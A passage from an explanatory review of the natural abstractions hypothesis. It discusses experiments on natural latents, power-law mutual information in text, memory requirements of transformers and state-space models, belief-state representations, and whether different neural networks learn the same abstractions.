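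In the most ambitious trial, which came after natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an image editor that was supposed to change natural latents inside a standard image-generation network. They hoped that these variables would match human concepts better than those in existing tools, so that each edit would feel like a direct change to something in the picture. The editor did not work very well, and they considered the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable by the end of 2024.

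Wentworth has said that the MNIST trial succeeded about as well as the later work, but that he held the later work to a higher standard. With the small network, he was satisfied if he could move anything in the picture in any natural way, whereas the editor had to do things like move one person's head. The reported success and the reported failure are therefore roughly the same result. Neither tests a theorem, since the theorems don't guarantee that a network gives each natural latent a separate control. They are weak evidence about the wider hypothesis and stronger evidence that putting it into practice is difficult.

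### How information in text falls with distance

Researchers have measured long-range information in text much more thoroughly. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) estimated the mutual information between two characters as a function of the distance between them, using 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, 114 megabytes of French text and 27 megabytes of articles from the magazine Slate. In all three, the mutual information fell roughly as a power of the distance. They noted that poems seemed to dominate the long-range information in the French sample, and code-like formatting in the Wikipedia sample.

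A Markov chain like the whispering line can't produce a power law, because its information about the past falls exponentially. Lin and Tegmark proved that the decline is still exponential when an observer sees only noisy outputs of such a chain.

They explained the slower decline in text with a toy grammar that starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with several new ones, the same process as the branching tree of bits. Suppose each symbol is a bit with two children, and each link flips the bit 10% of the time. Two symbols at distance d typically have a common ancestor about log₂ d levels up. Doubling the distance adds one level, and so adds two links to the path between them. This multiplies their correlation by 0.8², and their mutual information, which is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, by 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Because the information falls by the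 same factor each time the distance doubles, it follows a power law.

More recent measurements show the same slow decline. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports about 2 bits of mutual information between neighbouring symbols in natural languages, and between 0.1 and 0.5 bits at a distance of 512. It also describes an artificial generator of language-like data in which some variables update less often than others. When every variable updated at every step, the long-range information fell by 18%. This suggests that slow variables, like the slow bits in the earlier chain, carry some of that information, although most of it remained without them. *Large language models and the entropy of English* found that correlations between characters mostly disappear over five to ten characters, but some remain at distances of thousands. It cautions that these don't imply a direct dependence between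 characters so far apart.

Measurements on pairs of symbols are a poor test of the telephone theorem, because the theorem concerns all the variables in a layer together. Suppose a document has one of two equally likely topics, and each token is a bit that matches the topic 55% of the time. Any two tokens share only 0.00007 bits of information, but two blocks of 1,000 tokens share more than 0.99 bits, however far apart they are, because either block nearly always reveals the topic. A study of pairs would therefore find almost no shared information, although the topic is an excellent natural latent. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) notes that much of the earlier empirical work relied on simple two-point statistics between letters or on stand-ins for the information between longer windows.

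### Adjacent blocks and distant blocks

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, split passages into two adjacent halves and used Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the information the halves share. One estimate compares how many bits the model needs to encode the second half with and without the first half as context. The other compares the real second half with second halves taken from other passages. In books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the passage's length, over thousands of tokens. Other models, including DeepSeek V3, gave consistent results.

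This growth does not follow from how quickly the mutual information between pairs of variables falls with distance. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of normal distributions in which that information falls at the same rate. The mutual information between the two halves of a sequence grows as a power of its length in one family, but only as the logarithm of its length in the other.

The toy grammar is of the logarithmic kind. In a tree with about a million leaves, any cut between two neighbouring leaves has at most 20 branching points above it with descendants on both sides. Given the symbols at those points, the two sides are independent. If each symbol is a bit, the sides share at most 20 bits, and doubling the length of the text raises that limit by only one bit. The grammar therefore accounts for the decline in shared information between pairs but not for its growth between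 blocks.

A latent that makes two halves of a passage independent must contain at least as many bits as the halves share. In text, this shared information grows as a power of the passage's length, so a complete summary of the first half has to grow too. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 0.5, 0.82 and 0.95 for the exponent, which came from different methods, and consider all of them unreliable. If the text becomes 1,000 times as long, the shared information becomes about 32 times as large with an exponent of 0.5 and about 700 times as large with an exponent of 0.95. The summary could therefore become much smaller relative to the text in the first case, but would have to grow almost as fast as the text in the second.

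The law also conflicts with gKPD's assumption of sparse connections, at least when the variables are tokens. If each token depended directly on only the k tokens before it, those k tokens would separate the past from the future. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries at most about 15.6 bits, so two halves of any passage could share at most about 15.6 × k bits. If the shared information grew without limit as passages got longer, it would eventually exceed this bound for any fixed k. A network with hidden variables, such as a topic, might still be sparse.

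But Wentworth's abstractions concern distant things, and Chen and colleagues measured only adjacent blocks. One can bound what happens when the blocks are separated. Remove the first g tokens of the second half to leave a gap. Then

I(first half; rest of second half) ≥ I(first half; second half) − H(gap).

A gap of 100 tokens contains at most 1,560 bits. If the power law holds for long enough, two sufficiently long blocks must share information across that gap, and the amount must grow with their length. The bound becomes useless when the gap grows in proportion to the blocks, because the gap's entropy then grows faster than the shared information. The bound also doesn't cover a fixed passage and increasingly distant text, the case the telephone theorem addresses, so the measurements don't show how much of a chapter still matters many chapters later.

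Another limitation of the method, related to the encoding objection, is that a language model detects only the dependence it can use. If the second half of a document were an encrypted copy of the first, the halves would share all their information, but the model's estimate would be close to zero. In this respect the estimate may be more relevant to learned abstractions than the true mutual information, but it is not the quantity in the theorems.

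### What the growth requires of a network

Chen and colleagues derived a condition on networks from these measurements. Let z be everything a model stores about the text before the current token. The model's predictions depend on earlier text only through z, so z and the current token form a Markov blanket between the past and the model's predicted future. By the data processing inequality, the information the model can capture between two halves is at most

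C · dim(z) + log M,

where dim(z) is the number of stored values, C is the capacity of each and M is the size of the vocabulary. If the shared information grows with length, z has to grow at least as fast.

A transformer, the usual design for language models, meets this condition automatically because it stores new values for every token. Mamba, a state-space model, has a state of fixed size, so it must be larger to handle longer texts. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of model on artificial data with a known power law. GPT-2, a transformer, predicted about equally well at every length up to 4,096 tokens, while small Mamba models got worse as the text became longer. On books, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba performed about equally well early in a passage, but GPT-2 did better later. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 did worse than a 790-million-parameter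 Mamba early on but caught up by the later positions.

This is the clearest experimental support in this area for an informational constraint on networks, but the constraint only sets a minimum size for the memory, which gives no reason to expect small summaries. The constraint follows from the data processing inequality, which Wentworth's argument also relies on, and doesn't depend on the telephone theorem.

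The results count slightly against the argument that networks must form abstractions because they have no room for the details. The smallest GPT-2 stores 18,432 numbers for each token it reads, while a token from its vocabulary carries at most 15.6 bits, so its memory could hold the entire text many times over. Lack of space therefore doesn't force a transformer to form compact summaries, though it may still form them because they make later calculations easier.

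### Networks that track hidden states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for posterior summaries inside small transformers trained on sequences from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a posterior over the current hidden state and updates it with every token. For three hidden states, the posterior is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the network's activity to the triangle recovered this fractal.

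One of their processes repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that records whether they differ. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle starts and has just seen the first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but once the second is known, the first determines the third. The transformer's layers together represented distinctions like the one between a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1, even where they made no difference to the forecast for the next token.

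This result supports the premises about finding and storing a summary, in a setting where the right answer is known. It is also stronger than what follows from the lemma on posterior summaries, which implies at most that a good predictor's activity determines the posterior. The experiment found that a linear map is enough to recover the posterior from that activity.

However, it doesn't test the telephone theorem. When every hidden state can lead to every other, Lin and Tegmark's result implies that information about the distant past falls exponentially to zero. The limiting summary of the first token is then empty, while the network tracks a posterior over the present state that keeps changing. The experimenters also chose a small set of hidden states, so their result doesn't show that the posterior is small or readable in systems like ordinary language.

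### Do different networks agree?

The wider hypothesis predicts that different networks learn the same abstractions, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* lists several supporting findings. Different image-recognition networks often contain similar circuits and strongly correlated neurons, and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Language models of different sizes consistently develop components that continue a repeated pattern. Researchers can also often align the internal representations of two networks.

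The same review cites evidence against strong versions of the claim. In 2014 Li and colleagues found that some features appeared in one network but not in others. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that BERT language models from separate training runs generalized differently on later tasks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on the composition rules of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

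The group experiment is the most relevant to the encoding objection, because the task has one correct answer for every input. Networks that solve it perfectly must contain the same information about the answer, but they represented the problem differently. Natural latents guarantee translation between models that make the same predictions. The BERT result concerns that assumption, because it shows that models can do equally well on their training task and then disagree elsewhere.

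*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argued that networks trained on different data, with different goals and even on different media, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues scored how well two models agree on which items are closest together, with 1 meaning complete agreement. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16. The theorems imply nothing about the geometry of representations, which is what this kind of study measures. Low scores would therefore be compatible with every theorem, though high scores would support the wider hypothesis.

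Agreement can also come from similarities between the learners. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that this explains nearly all of the agreement, and gives the example of a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the inner square black and the rim white. If both must use short programs, the first will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim". The pixels start in a random configuration. If they are independent, the starting grid has no redundant information, so neither set of categories is an abstraction in Wentworth's sense, and the players would learn them only because of how the game is scored.

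Wentworth replied that systems don't need similar goals or training pressures to converge, and that if systems differing in these ways failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest falsifications of the hypothesis. He added that the systems must share most of their environment and have acquired fairly general abilities, so a narrow player of the pixel game wouldn't count. In his view, a system can model the world without natural abstractions, but using them is much more efficient. Networks that all learn from human photographs and text are a weak test of the hypothesis, since they share their data and often much of their design.

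Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, so that agents choose among distinct concepts rather than from a continuous range. For example, one network might store a gear's rotation speed and temperature separately, while another stores their sum and difference in suitable units. Both networks hold the same information, and each pair is easy to compute from the other. According to *Natural Abstractions*, none of the theorems favours either pair, because they define only the whole summary, not its parts. If many capable networks stored such mixtures in arbitrary proportions, that would count against the hypothesis, though every theorem would still hold.
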